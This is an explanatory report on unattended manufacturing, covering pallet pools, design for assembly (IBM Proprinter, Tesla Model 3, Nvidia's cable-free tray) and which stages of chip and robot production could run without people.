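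Cycle time matters as much as lot size. If one part takes ten hours to machine, even a lot of one keeps the machine running through the night. Long cycle times helped a spare-parts maker described in Cutting Tool Engineering, which produces about 85 different parts in batches of one to 50. The job seemed to need a person to load the lathe until the engineers considered the cycle times. Workers now put the day's parts on conveyors in any position. A robot finds each part with a camera and turns it around if necessary, and the system groups parts that use the same tooling.

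3D printing combines long cycles with very simple changeovers. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) describes an Arizona company, Athena 3D, whose printers used to stand idle after each print until an operator changed the print bed. Operators sometimes had 16 printers to change. Now a robot puts the finished bed on a rack and fits a clean one, and software starts the next job. The next part can be different because the printer builds it from a new file on the same kind of plain bed. Athena's technicians say they make twice as many parts as before.

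### Fabco-Air's nights and weekends

Fabco-Air, which makes pneumatic actuators and valves in Gainesville, Florida, seems to be an exception to the rule that automation needs high volume and low variety. By 2023 it had been running machines unattended for 18 years, even though much of its product is "low volume, high mix", as its director of operations, Kevin Cradduck, told Machine Design. According to its profile on Automation World, the company offers custom products designed and shipped within 72 hours.

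During the day, the machinists set up the lathes and check that they make good parts. The lathes then run all night and all weekend, with magazines that feed in metal bars. Robots have started to replace the simple collectors that catch finished parts. The robots show each part to a camera system, which can send tool corrections to the lathe. If a tool breaks, the system can stop the lathe or let it continue and keep the suspect parts separate.

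A bar magazine can hold enough stock for many hours of machining. Modern Machine Shop's *Modern Bar Feeds Bring New Life to Automatic Swiss Lathes* describes one that holds up to 40 bars, which workers at another shop fill at the end of the second shift. If each bar is 3 metres long and each part uses 60 mm, 40 bars make 2,000 parts, which take nearly 17 hours at 30 seconds each.

Lot size still limits how long Fabco-Air can run unattended, though. If a person sets up each job, a lathe with a five-minute cycle needs a lot of 192 parts to keep working through a 16-hour night, and 744 for a 62-hour weekend. Cradduck doesn't give lot sizes, but he says that if a lathe stops with only two hours of work left, nobody comes in to restart it.

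Fabco-Air can still make many different products because it has more than one lathe. A plant that sets up a different part on each of 20 lathes can have 20 different parts by morning without any overnight changeovers. Custom products may also share some ordinary components, which the company could make in larger lots. Fabco-Air is therefore good evidence that a plant can run unattended without a large volume of any one product, but weaker evidence about small lots. Its lights-out work is also limited to machining, mostly turning. Cradduck spoke of adding robots to assembly as a future step.

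Some lathes can change jobs by themselves. Modern Machine Shop's *YCM Alliance* describes one that checks whether it has enough bar left for the next batch. If not, it searches the schedule for another part it can make from what remains, and the lathe and bar feeder adjust automatically. This works because the parts come from the same bar stock and the lathe already has the right tools.

### Pallet pools

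A pallet pool lets a milling machine switch between parts that need different fixtures without a worker present. The pallets are metal plates that all fit into the machine the same way, whatever fixture they carry. During the day, workers clamp blanks into the fixtures, and a crane or shuttle stores the loaded pallets beside the machine. At night, the controller loads a pallet, runs the matching program and then swaps in the next pallet.

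Suppose the pool holds 24 different jobs, each a single part that takes 40 minutes. If a person had to change the fixture after every part, the machine could run alone for only 40 minutes. With the pool, the unattended run is the sum of all the jobs:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{24} Q_i t_i = 24 \times 1 \times 40 = 960 \text{ minutes}$$

This is 16 hours. If each exchange takes a minute, the machine loses about 2% of its time.

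Modern Machine Shop's *Cell Works the Night Shift* describes Westwood Precision, a 35-person shop in Everett, Washington, that makes lots of one to 250 or more. Before each job on its older machines, operators had to remove the last setup, change the fixture and its base plate, exchange tools, load a program and measure the first tool. The shop wanted to keep at least 30 jobs ready to run, and it has a pool of 48 pallets. Its newer machine is in use for nearly 94% of a 24-hour day, even though the shift manager turns out the lights and locks the doors at 12:30 every night.

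The shop chose only aluminium jobs, because variations in steel and other iron-based metals could cause trouble when nobody was there. They were all repeat jobs, so the shop could prepare them before an order came in.

Tool storage further limits variety. Westwood's parts need between 20 and 100 tools each, and the machine holds 262. If each of 24 jobs needed 20 tools of its own, the total would be 480, not counting spares for worn tools. The jobs therefore have to share most of their tools, or the shop has to buy a larger magazine.

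According to Techspex's *Pallets Provoke a State of Flow*, Continental Machining in Albuquerque uses its ten pallets for small lots by day and larger lots on a lightly attended night shift. The owner, Kelly Denison, is willing to run the machine at 75% of its normal speed at night to make it more reliable. At that speed, a 40-minute job takes 53 minutes, so a 16-hour night would fit 18 jobs instead of 24. The shop makes fewer parts, but it needs fewer pallets and its tools are less likely to break.

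Larger installations, known as flexible manufacturing systems, connect several machine tools to one computer-controlled store of pallets. According to a National Academies Press book, they are more valuable to a batch manufacturer whose machining needs change often than to a mass producer of standard parts. The common rule would suggest the opposite, but the ability to switch between jobs is a batch manufacturer's main reason to buy this equipment, and a mass producer has less use for it.

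### Has the human work gone or only moved?

If clamping and preparation take ten minutes per job, about the limit that MacKay gives for a setup, the day shift does four hours of work to prepare the 24 jobs for a 16-hour night. If an operator previously stood beside the machine for all 16 hours, this arrangement eliminates three quarters of the labour and moves the rest to the daytime.

If each new part needs two hours of programming and testing, 24 new parts take 48 hours of skilled work, three times as long as the machining. Making a wide variety of parts therefore takes much less skilled work when the parts have been made before. At MacKay, an operator can repeat an old job by entering its number and pressing start.

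MacKay's experience suggests the savings are real. According to Hanson, the shop replaced 12 separate machines with two cells of three machines each. Uptime rose from 40% to as much as 95%, so the six machines can do about a fifth more cutting than the 12 did. The shop expanded its capability without adding operators, but its supervisor describes the cells as "lightly attended, but not lights out". People still set the limits for tool wear and decide what the system should do when a tool is missing.

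Pallets also let a shop divide the remaining work by skill. A less skilled worker can load and unload parts while an experienced machinist tests new programs, as Cutting Tool Engineering's *What's on your pallet?* explains. Robots can take over some of the loading, but the magazine's guide to lights-out production recommends pallet systems particularly for parts that are too heavy for a robot, hard to load or held in manual clamps. Workers still clamp these parts, even though the changeover is automated.

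Some parts made overnight also need hand work afterward. For one part at Westwood, removing the burrs by hand used to take more than seven minutes. The new machine cuts more cleanly, which reduced this to less than one minute. Machining the part takes three minutes and 45 seconds, so an eight-hour night could produce 128 of them and leave up to about two hours of deburring for the morning.

### Money and physical possibility

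Total volume mainly affects whether automation is profitable. A robot that can assemble a product a million times can also assemble it once, but at low volume the firm may never recover the setup cost if it could hire workers at current wages instead. If there were no workers to hire, low volume would no longer favour manual assembly. It would still favour general-purpose robots over dedicated machines, because building a dedicated machine takes materials and effort whatever the wage rate. This matters for chip-making tools, which manufacturers build in small numbers.

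Small lots limit how long a machine can run unattended only if a person has to do the changeover. With automatic changeovers, as at Athena and Westwood, even a lot of one can run at night. Lights-out production therefore doesn't physically require long runs of identical parts, at least in machining and 3D printing.

Each new version of a product takes engineering time, which adds cost, though AI may reduce that time. Equipment also limits variety, because a machine can make only what its tools, grippers and fixtures can handle. Westwood's night shift works partly because the shop picked jobs within that range. For a part outside it, somebody still has to design a way to hold the part, write the program and check the first piece.

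## Redesigning products so that machines can make them

For its night shift, Westwood Precision picked jobs that suited its machine. A company that designs its own product can instead change the product. Many of the traits that make a product hard for robots to build come from its particular design, and a different design can do the same job without them. For example, a server can carry signals between circuit boards without cables, and a printer can hold its motor in place without screws. The plate with trimmed edges and the robot-friendly connectors of Next2OEM were small examples of the same approach.

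Design for assembly means designing a product to have few parts that are easy to feed, orient and join. Geoffrey Boothroyd, whose formula for jammed machines appeared earlier, and his colleague Peter Dewhurst developed the best-known method. It became popular in the early 1980s, and more than 850 companies have adopted it, according to *Countering Old-School Views on Design* by Rapoza, who works for the firm that sells the method as software.

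### Three tests for a part

Boothroyd and Dewhurst start by asking whether each part has to be separate from the others. They accept three reasons:

- The part has to move relative to the parts already in place. Small movements don't count if a springy section of a larger part could provide them.
- It has to be made of a different material, for example to insulate its neighbours.
- If it were joined to its neighbour, nobody could put the other necessary parts in or take them out.

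If a part meets none of these three criteria, the designer should try to eliminate it or merge it with another. Screws and washers nearly always fail all three, because they only hold other parts together.

The method then compares the design with an ideal one:

$$E = \frac{3N}{T}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parts that pass at least one test, and $T$ is the time in seconds that a person takes to assemble the whole product. The 3 is the time in seconds that an easy part takes to pick up and insert. *Hand-Calculated Savings* (Range, 2013) explains that engineers estimate $T$ from charts. One chart gives the time to handle a part, based on its size, its symmetry and whether it needs tweezers or another tool. Another gives the time to insert the part and, if necessary, fasten it.

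Suppose a small temperature sensor has a base, a circuit board and a cover held down by four screws and four washers. The times below are invented but realistic.

| Part | Does it pass a test? | With screws | With a snap-on cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes, since every product needs a first part | 3 s | 3 s |
| Circuit board | Yes, different material | 5 s | 5 s |
| Cover | Yes, or the board could not go in | 4 s | 5 s |
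| Four washers | No | 16 s | – |
| Four screws | No | 32 s | – |
| **Total** | $N$ = 3 | 60 s | 13 s |

The index is 9/60, or 15%, with screws and 9/13, or 69%, with the snap-on cover.

The index measures hand assembly, but removing parts also reduces stoppages in machine assembly. In Boothroyd's earlier example, 1% of parts are faulty and half of the faulty ones cause a jam. At that rate, a machine that feeds 11 parts per sensor stops about once every 18 sensors, while one that feeds three parts stops about once every 67.

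### Rules for the parts that remain

The parts that remain after the tests should all go in from one direction, preferably from above so that gravity holds each part where the robot leaves it. The robot then never has to turn the product over, which would take time and make the product's position less certain. Turning the product over slows people down too. Range's model adds a penalty whenever a technician has to reposition the work, for example to put the same type of screw into both sides.

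Designers should put a chamfer on any hole or peg that has to fit closely. Adding one to the drawing costs very little, while a robot accurate enough to assemble the parts without it would be very expensive and might be impossible to build.

Snap fits are usually better than screws, because one push both places the part and fastens it. If a product needs screws, they should all be the same size, so that one feeder and one screwdriver can handle them, and they should be accessible from above.

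Range, who works for the design consultancy Acorn, applied these rules to an assembly of moving lenses for focusing lasers. The customer's prototype had 374 parts and took a technician an hour to put together. Acorn replaced screws and snap rings with parts that drop into place, and a single cover holds more than 80 of them. The new design had 148 parts, and its first prototype took 30 minutes to assemble.

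Although the assembly time halved, the efficiency index rose only from 16.6% to 20.7%. The likely reason is that Acorn had removed many parts that passed the tests, which lowered $N$. The formula implies that $N$ fell from about 184 to about 107. One of the removed parts was an idler gear, which only passes motion between two other gears. It counts as essential because it has to turn, but a different arrangement of gears could do without it. The index is therefore useful for comparing ways of building one mechanism, but less useful when the designer changes the mechanism itself.

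### IBM's Proprinter

Until 1985, IBM sold a Japanese printer, the Epson MX-80, under its own name. It then replaced the Epson with its own printer, the Proprinter (Fastie, 1985, *Printers and other Comdex wonders*). IBM's engineers designed the Proprinter for an automated assembly line. They used as few parts as possible and avoided screws, springs, pulleys and belts, according to HomeComputerMuseum's *IBM Proprinter 4201*.

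Boothroyd and Dewhurst compared the two printers by their own method:

| | Epson MX-80 | IBM Proprinter |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and subassemblies | 152 | 32 |
| Estimated time to assemble by hand | 1,866 s (31 minutes) | 170 s (just under 3 minutes) |
| Average time per part | 12.3 s | 5.3 s |

The Proprinter takes about an eleventh of the time to assemble because it has fewer than a quarter as many parts, and each takes less than half as long to insert. The inventors of the method made this comparison and had reason to choose a flattering example, but that choice alone can't explain a difference this large.

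IBM built a highly automated line for the Proprinter in Charlotte, North Carolina. Assembly engineers usually say the company then found that people could put the printer together so quickly that the robots were hard to justify. Labor costs are consistent with this account. At $20 an hour for labor, assembling the Epson by hand costs $10.37 and assembling the Proprinter costs 94 cents. The redesign saves more than $9 a printer before anyone buys a robot, and robots can save at most the remaining 94 cents. A $10 million automated line would have to make at least 10.6 million Proprinters to pay for itself. It would have needed fewer than a million Epsons, if robots could have assembled them. A line for the simpler printer should cost less to build, which would narrow the gap.

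Designing a product for robots can therefore make it much easier for them to assemble while weakening the economic case for using them. The fact that people assemble a Proprinter by hand does not show that a machine couldn't. Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular Design for Assembly 1980s Style* (2021) describes a 1980s film in which Westinghouse, an American electrical manufacturer, used the printer to teach its engineers design for assembly.

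Design is usually less powerful than showpieces like this can suggest. Engineers often repeat that it determines 80% of a product's manufacturing cost. Ulrich and Pearson (1993), in *Does Product Design Really Determine 80% of Manufacturing Cost?*, traced one version of the claim to a study at Ford, which an employee told them was "just an informal survey". They then took apart 18 coffee makers and estimated what each would cost to make in better and worse factories. Differences in design changed the cost slightly less than differences between factories did. However, they compared only designs already on sale and deliberately excluded radical departures, so their result is weak evidence about a change as large as the Proprinter. They also measured cost, not whether a machine could do the work.

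### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla automated first and redesigned afterwards. It began making the Model 3 in July 2017, on lines with far more robots than other carmakers used, and planned to reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of that year. By the end of March 2018 it was making about 2,000 a week.

In a letter to shareholders that spring, Tesla admitted it had added too much automation too quickly. It had returned to manual or partly automated work on parts of the battery-module line and of the system that moved materials around the factory, and on two steps of general assembly, where a painted body becomes a finished car. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told CBS News that the company had also torn out a complicated network of conveyor belts.

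Tesla didn't name the two assembly steps. A few weeks earlier, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein had warned about this part of the factory. They wrote that robots can tighten a bolt to the same torque every time but, unlike people, don't notice a crooked thread or a damaged seal and adjust for it.

The best-known failure was a Tesla robot that put glass-fibre mats on top of the battery pack. Musk described it to financial analysts in May 2018. The robot used a camera to find each fluffy mat, pick it up and glue it down. Tesla had great trouble making it work because the mats were hard to handle in the same ways as cut cloth. Eventually Musk asked what the mats were for. They were supposed to reduce noise, so Tesla measured the sound inside a car with and without them, found no difference and removed them from the design.

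In a 2021 interview, Musk added that the battery engineers had thought the mats were for noise, while the noise engineers had thought they were for fire protection. He said he had worked in the wrong order, first trying to automate the step, then trying to speed it up, and only then asking whether the part was necessary. This is Musk's own account, though it reflects poorly on him.

Boothroyd and Dewhurst's tests might not have caught the mistake. A soft mat passes as a separate part because its material differs from the steel or aluminium under it. The tests determine whether a part must be separate, on the assumption that the product needs the part's function. Somebody has to check that assumption first, by measurement if possible.

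Tesla gave up only some of its Model 3 automation, though people often cite the car as proof that car factories need workers. Robots kept welding the bodies. Tesla's German automation subsidiary built a new automated battery-module line, which Tesla flew to its Nevada factory. Tesla reached 5,000 Model 3s in the last week of June 2018, and about a fifth of them came from an extra assembly line in a tent, where people did much more of the work. Tesla therefore gave some tasks to people, used better machines for others, and eliminated the task involving the mats.

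### Nvidia's cable-free tray

The robots that Nvidia and Foxconn tried on the GB300 server had trouble with cabled connectors. For its next server, Vera Rubin, Nvidia removed nearly all the cables from the compute trays, the 18 flat metal drawers that hold the processors in each server cabinet, or rack.

In the new tray described in *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), a circuit board called the midplane stands upright across the middle. Two large modules with the processors plug into the back of it, and the networking, power and management modules plug into the front. Each module slides along a metal guide until its connectors meet those on the midplane, so nobody needs to see the connectors to line them up. A loading mechanism then pushes the module fully in and locks it, and the same movement joins the pipes for the cooling water. The guides serve the same purpose as a chamfer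 on a peg or hole, so the robot only has to put each module at the start of its guide.

Nvidia could do this only because it also changed the tray's cooling and layout. The older tray was partly cooled by fans, and a midplane would have blocked the air. The new one uses only water. Nvidia also moved the network chips from the back of the tray to the front. This shortened the path of the fastest signals, which had needed cables because they lose too much strength in a circuit board. Slower signals now travel the long distance, about half a metre, through the boards.

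Sources describe Nvidia's figures for the improvement inconsistently. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the new tray had no cables instead of 43 and took five minutes to assemble instead of two hours, according to the transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. He repeated in a press session that the time was for assembly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang discusses the economics of inference, power delivery, and more*. Klotz, in *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*, calls the same figures "installation times", which could suggest the work of setting up a server in a data centre.

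The maintenance figure is for a different tray, the switch tray, which connects the processors in a rack to one another. Replacing it takes six minutes instead of 100, according to heise online's *DGX Vera Rubin*. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that Nvidia also advertises "18 times faster assembly and service". That figure combines both kinds of work but matches neither, since assembly is 24 times faster and replacement about 17 times.

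| What Nvidia measured | Older server | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling one compute tray in the factory | 2 hours, or 2 to 3 | 5 minutes |
| Compute trays assembled correctly the first time | About 20% at the start of production | 95% |
| Replacing one switch tray in a data centre | 100 minutes | 6 minutes |

The longer assembly time and the success rates come from Andrew Bell, Nvidia's head of hardware engineering, in Fast Company's *Where Nvidia is going, it doesn’t need cables*. Harry McCracken's article gives the old tray 50 or 60 cables, which differs from Huang's count. Bell says the new tray still has two cables, one for power and one to connect the tray to the network.

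The five minutes cover less work than the two hours did. Chu and colleagues explain that workers used to fit the cold plates, the metal blocks that carry water over the chips, during final assembly of the tray. Now the plates arrive already attached to the modules. Attaching them still takes time, but at an earlier stage that the five minutes don't include. The total reduction in time is probably large, but less than 24-fold.

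Small errors add up quickly when a product has many connections. If the old tray had 50 or 60 cables, workers had 100 to 120 ends to plug in. If each end went in correctly 98.5% of the time and nothing else went wrong, only about 19% of trays would be right. This is close to the 20% that Bell reports, so the workers may have been quite good at each connection. The new tray has ten modules. At the same success rate per module, 86% of trays would be right, and reaching Bell's 95% would take a rate of 99.5%. On these assumptions, most of the improvement comes from having fewer things to connect, and the rest from making them easier to connect.

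At five minutes a tray, a success rate of 95% means one bad tray every 100 minutes on average. Bell expects factories to reach 98% or 99% after a month. At 99%, a factory would get one bad tray every eight hours and 20 minutes, or slightly less than one a shift. The old tray's success rate also rose with practice, though Bell doesn't say by how much.

Factories can now automate more of the tray's assembly, according to Fast Company. Robots don't have to learn to handle 50 cables, because circuit-board factories now make most of those connections as copper tracks inside the boards. This moves the work from cable assembly, one of the least automated jobs in electronics, to circuit-board manufacturing, one of the most automated.

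The rest of the rack still contains many cables. Huang said the spine connecting the trays has 5,000 copper cables, totaling two miles in length. Chu and colleagues report that this many cables caused reliability problems in the previous generation. Vera Rubin needed twice the data rate, which could have required 10,000 cables. Nvidia avoided this by sending signals both ways along each wire at once.

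### Limits of redesign

Some parts have to be flexible. The wires in a robot's arm must bend at every joint, and a shirt has to move with the person wearing it. A designer can shorten the wires or guide them through a channel, but can't replace them with a rigid bar. Rapoza's main example, a rear lamp for a heavy vehicle, needed rubber mounts to protect it from vibration, and even the simplified design kept one.

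The lamp also shows that a cheaper product can require a more expensive part. The original assembly had 37 parts, took 13 minutes to put together and cost $88 including installation. The manufacturer cut this to $42 by using thinner steel and leaving out the rubber mounts and a protective guard. Adding a guard and a rubber mount to that version would have raised its cost to over $60. Rapoza's firm made the bracket and guard part of a casting that already covered the vehicle's transmission, which brought the cost to $48 and kept every function. The manufacturer's designer said he would never do it because the new casting would cost too much. The casting did cost more, but it eliminated enough other parts to make up for this.

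These are estimates from the firm's own software, and they include a share of the cost of the mould for the casting. If the manufacturer made only a few vehicles, that share would be much larger and the welded bracket might be cheaper. Nvidia faced a similar choice on a larger scale. Chu and colleagues estimate that the new server uses about 2.3 times the area of high-grade circuit board, made from more expensive materials. They think faster assembly and fewer bad trays more than cover the added cost.

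Merging parts can make repairs harder. If a rock breaks the original lamp guard, the owner can unbolt it and fit another, but with the new design, the owner may have to replace the transmission cover. Snap fits also make repairs harder if they break when somebody opens the case.

Vera Rubin avoids this problem because its modules plug in and pull out. Huang said that replacing a switch tray in the older server meant shutting down a rack worth about $3 million, while the newer server keeps running during the swap. Nvidia also put some of the memory in sockets, though soldering it to the board would have needed fewer parts. Designing for repair can therefore mean keeping joints that designing for assembly would remove. The choice matters more in a factory without mechanics, because a robot has to do the repairs and can replace a module on a guide rail much more easily than a chip soldered to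 a board.

Redesign also gets harder once production is near. Range describes a maker of industrial test equipment that planned to build 14,000 units. Each had more than 1,700 parts and took 6.5 hours to assemble, against a target of three. Without changes, the extra assembly time would total 49,000 hours. But the company had already paid for the moulds for most of the plastic parts, so Acorn had to look first for improvements that didn't alter those parts.

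Designs can also change faster than a factory can rebuild its line. Neuromeka took more than a year to develop its motor-assembly robot and fit it into production. If the motor had changed every year, the robot would have been out of date before it was ready. Avdeev reports that Nvidia considered fixed assembly lines impractical for the GB300 test trays, partly because it brings out new servers about once a year.

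Designers can make automation easier by keeping some features the same across product generations and customer versions. Huang said that a rack contains some 80,000 components and that changing them all every year would be a waste, so Nvidia fitted Vera Rubin into the existing rack design. Inside the tray, large customers can substitute their own network and management modules if they have the same outer shape and connector. A robot that slides a module along a guide can install either version without a new gripper or much new programming.

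## Which parts of chip and robot production could run without people

A server made of plug-in modules comes near the end of a production chain that begins with quartz. Most steps in the chain handle huge numbers of rigid pieces whose positions are always known. The robots that might one day run the whole chain are harder to build because they contain more cables and more parts that must fit together closely.

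In the tables below, "suitable" means existing types of machine could run a step for a shift or longer once someone stocks them. "Partly suitable" means machines can do much of the work but still need people several times a shift. "Resistant" means people do most of the work, or robots fail too often to work alone. The ratings are judgments about normal operation and leave out repairs.

### From quartz to servers

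| Step | Rating | Deciding trait | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon refining | Suitable | Continuous material | Take out finished rods and break them up |
| Wafers | Suitable | Predictable process | Load silicon and prepare each crystal |
| Chip fabrication | Suitable | Known position | Service the machines |
| Packaging | Suitable | Known position | Restock materials and clear jams |
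| Circuit boards | Suitable | Known position | Replace reels and fit some odd-shaped parts |
| Servers | Partly suitable | Product design | Plug in cables and correct bad connections |

Refiners heat quartz with carbon to make crude silicon, turn it into a liquid compound and distil the compound to remove impurities. They then deposit pure silicon from the vapour onto hot rods. The material stays in pipes for much of the process, as in any chemical plant, but somebody has to open the reactor at the end of each batch.

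Wafer makers melt silicon and slowly pull a single crystal from it, which can take more than a day. They then saw the crystal into discs and polish them. Each batch is only one crystal, but the slow pull still lets the equipment run unattended for a long time.

Chip factories, or fabs, track every wafer in standard carriers through hundreds of steps. Packaging machines later pick the separate chips off a frame, attach them to a base, connect them and seal them in. The connections may be only hundredths of a millimetre apart, but machines can make them because the chips are rigid and start in known places.

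The rating for servers is the least certain. Robots struggled with the cabled connectors of Nvidia's GB300, while Foxconn has reportedly automated assembly of the nearly cable-free Vera Rubin tray. That line has no published failure rate, so it might run unattended for minutes or for days. The racks still contain thousands of cables.

### From machined housings to finished robots

Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. They make many of the parts in these robots in far larger numbers, including tens of billions of bearings a year, nearly all of which they sell to other industries.

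| Part or step | Rating | Deciding trait | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machined housings | Suitable | Rigidity | Machine shops make similar parts overnight |
| Gears and reducers | Partly suitable | Easy fits | Machines cut the gears; assembly needs close fits |
| Bearings | Suitable | Volume and variety | Tens of billions a year, in standard sizes |
| Motors | Partly suitable | Rigidity | Machines wind the coils; loose cables need more care |
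| Batteries | Suitable | Continuous material | Machines coat long rolls of metal foil |
| Wiring | Resistant | Rigidity | People assemble most harnesses by hand |
| Hands | Resistant | Easy fits | About 50 actuators in each hand of Tesla's Optimus |
| Final assembly | Partly suitable | Easy fits | A humanoid factory plans to have 500 staff |
| Calibration | Suitable | Predictable process | A robot can repeat a fixed series of test movements |

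A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, which are sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that existing factories make enough of the scarcest types for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if all of them went to humanoids. This shortage is weak evidence about whether reducer production can be automated. The tolerances are in micrometres, much coarser than in a chip, and the work needs no clean room, so Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030. Assembling reducers is harder to automate than cutting the gears, because several parts have to turn together with almost no play.

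Making motors also combines easy and difficult work. Neuromeka's robot attached the power cables reliably, but people had to load it by hand often. If feeders did the loading, motors would deserve a better rating.

Hands are harder to assemble because their many small joints leave little room for a gripper to work. A pair of Optimus hands has 100 actuators, which are motors with the gears or screws that let them move a joint. If each actuator needed only one cable connection, a robot would have to fail less than once in about 1,950 connections for 95% of the pairs to have no bad ones. A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by using simple grippers instead of hands. Denain and Rivière point out that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers, so robots that make other robots may not need human-like hands.

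The best public evidence on final assembly comes from RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid factory in the United States. Agility plans to employ 500 people there and make 10,000 robots a year, though Denain and Rivière think 6,000 is more realistic. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, each robot takes 100 to 167 hours of staff time, not counting the work of making its parts. Some of those hours go to moving materials, testing and management, so the total is only a rough guide to assembly time.

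Calibration comes last and is easier to automate. The robot moves through a set of positions while a camera or laser measures where its arm actually is, and software calculates corrections for small errors in its joints and links. Once the robot is on its stand, nobody needs to touch it during the procedure.

### Lithography machines, made by the dozen

The production lines in both tables depend on capital goods, and many of these come from factories that make only a few dozen a year. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A laser hits droplets of molten tin, and the hot vapour gives off the ultraviolet light. Mirrors then project the pattern of a mask onto the wafer.

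ASML (2026) estimated that it could make about 65 low-NA EUV machines, the standard kind, in 2026. It planned to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30% in 2028, to about 110. By October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, no longer expected this to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

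Each EUV machine has about 100,000 parts, according to Penn's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*. *EUV system assembly*, a photo caption on the trade site Optics.org, gives 80,000 for an earlier model. At 100,000 parts each, the 65 machines produced in a year contain 6.5 million parts. A fast circuit-board assembly machine could place that many components in less than three days.

Special equipment is hard to justify at such low volumes. An average feeder bowl takes 40 hours to build. If it supplied a part that each EUV machine uses once, it would deliver 65 parts a year. Spread over one year's production, building the bowl would take 37 minutes of work per part, while a person could pick up each part in a few seconds.

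ASML also keeps changing its products. DHL, the logistics company, quotes an ASML manager who counted about 6,000 engineering changes a year across ASML's machines, or about 24 every working day. Some would affect only software or a single part, but a robot's fixed program would need frequent revision.

ASML's job advertisement *EUV Assembler* describes a two-shift job putting together precision modules, adjusting them to match drawings, and testing them for leaks and electrical faults. The assembler also helps find the cause of problems, exchanges parts, and handles "delicate high-tech surfaces".

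Mirrors show how costly a mistake with a surface can be. The light reflects about eleven times on its way to the wafer, and each mirror returns at most 70% of it, according to Winston, who writes about the EUV supply chain on Substack. The share that arrives is therefore at most

$$0.7^{11} \approx 0.02$$

or 2%. If a thin layer of dirt lowered every mirror from 70% to 69%, the wafer would receive about 15% less light.

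ASML doesn't publish how many hours of assembly work go into each machine, but more than 1,300 people work in manufacturing at its plant in Wilton, Connecticut, according to ASML's *No two days are alike in this fast-paced precision cleanroom environment*. They make the modules that hold and move the mask, along with some optical parts. Another 400 or more people in San Diego make light sources and related modules. People set out the parts as well as assembling them. In ASML's *Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing*, Jim Love, who runs the San Diego factory, says every part has to reach a space of a couple of square metres exactly when the team needs it.

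A cruder measure comes from ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, which lists more than 44,000 employees and sales of 535 lithography systems of all kinds, or about 82 employees per system sold. The figure includes researchers, service engineers and office staff but excludes employees of ASML's 5,100 suppliers.

Much of this supply chain could still run automatically. Many of the parts are rigid pieces of metal, which a shop with a pallet pool can machine overnight, even in batches of one. Joining, adjusting and testing them are harder to automate. The most specialised parts are another difficulty. Winston writes that the hardest ones each have exactly one qualified supplier. These suppliers also need specialised capital goods, such as the very large chambers in which the German company Zeiss measures mirrors for the newest EUV machines. Factories make these chambers in even smaller numbers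 than lithography machines.

### What technicians do in an automated fab

Since wafers need almost no human handling in a modern fab, technicians spend their time on the machines. Etching machines, which use a reactive gas to cut patterns into the wafer, are a good example because residue builds up inside them and the gas wears away some of their parts. A typical cleaning goes as follows:

1. The technician takes the machine out of production, flushes out the dangerous gases, lets the chamber cool and opens it.
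2. The technician lifts out the worn and dirty parts and wipes residue off the walls.
3. Clean parts and new rubber seals go in, and the technician tightens the bolts evenly so that the lid doesn't leak.
4. Pumps empty the chamber, and a sensor checks for leaks.
5. The machine processes test wafers until its cutting speed is normal and few particles land on the wafers.

Machines already do most of the last two steps. The other steps require dexterity, but they are easier to automate because the chamber is always in the same place, its design is known, and the fab can schedule the cleaning in advance. In 2024, Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, introduced a mobile robot arm that can fit some parts and tighten bolts inside these machines, although a technician guides it.

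Repairing an unexpected fault is harder to automate. If a chamber won't hold a vacuum, the cause might be a scratched seal, a loose fitting, a cracked window or a faulty sensor. The technician has to decide what to test, reach past hoses and cables whose positions vary, and remove parts that may be stuck. A particular combination of faults may occur only once in several years, so its repair has, in effect, a lot size of one.

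Good design can make repairs easier for both people and robots. EUV Litho, a consultancy run by an EUV specialist, published an account of a visit to ASML's factory in 2019. It reported that technicians had to take apart a large section of earlier EUV machines to replace the collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin. ASML had since added doors for replacing the collector and organised the wiring. It had also changed the tin supply so that users could add solid bars of tin without letting air into the chamber.

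The visitor expected these changes to raise uptime to 90% or more. At 90%, a fab with 20 such scanners would have two out of service on average. Some of that downtime would be planned maintenance, but all of it currently requires human work.

ASML employs about 10,000 people in customer support, including service engineers and specialists who help customers use its machines. DHL's older article gives 2,000 field engineers and 150,000 shipments of parts a year, or about 410 a day. ASML reuses 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factory, so workshops also have to inspect and repair worn parts in unpredictable condition.

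These figures are for one supplier, and a fab buys machines from many. If a fab had 1,000 machines and each needed a technician once every 30 days, a technician would have to attend to one every 43 minutes on average. Without technicians, production would slow down as machines failed, because a fab has several machines for most steps, and it would stop once all the machines for any essential step had failed.

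### Why the chain seems to need people or general-purpose robots

The evidence so far supports an argument with four premises:

1. Machines can run most high-volume steps in chip and robot production with nobody present.
2. To continue for years, these steps need repairs and new capital goods.
3. Repairs and capital goods made in small numbers lack many of the traits that help automation.
4. Work that lacks these traits needs either people or robots with general skills.

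If all four are true, the production chain as a whole needs people or general-purpose robots, even if most of its factories run unstaffed at night.

The claim about high-volume steps is well supported for chips, at least for a shift at a time. For robots, it depends on how designers deal with wiring and hands. The need for repairs and replacements is hard to dispute, although spare machines can postpone it. Computer chips also wear out. The research organisation AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. A group of AI systems running on 6 million GPUs of evenly mixed ages, each lasting six years, would need a million new ones every year to stay the same size.

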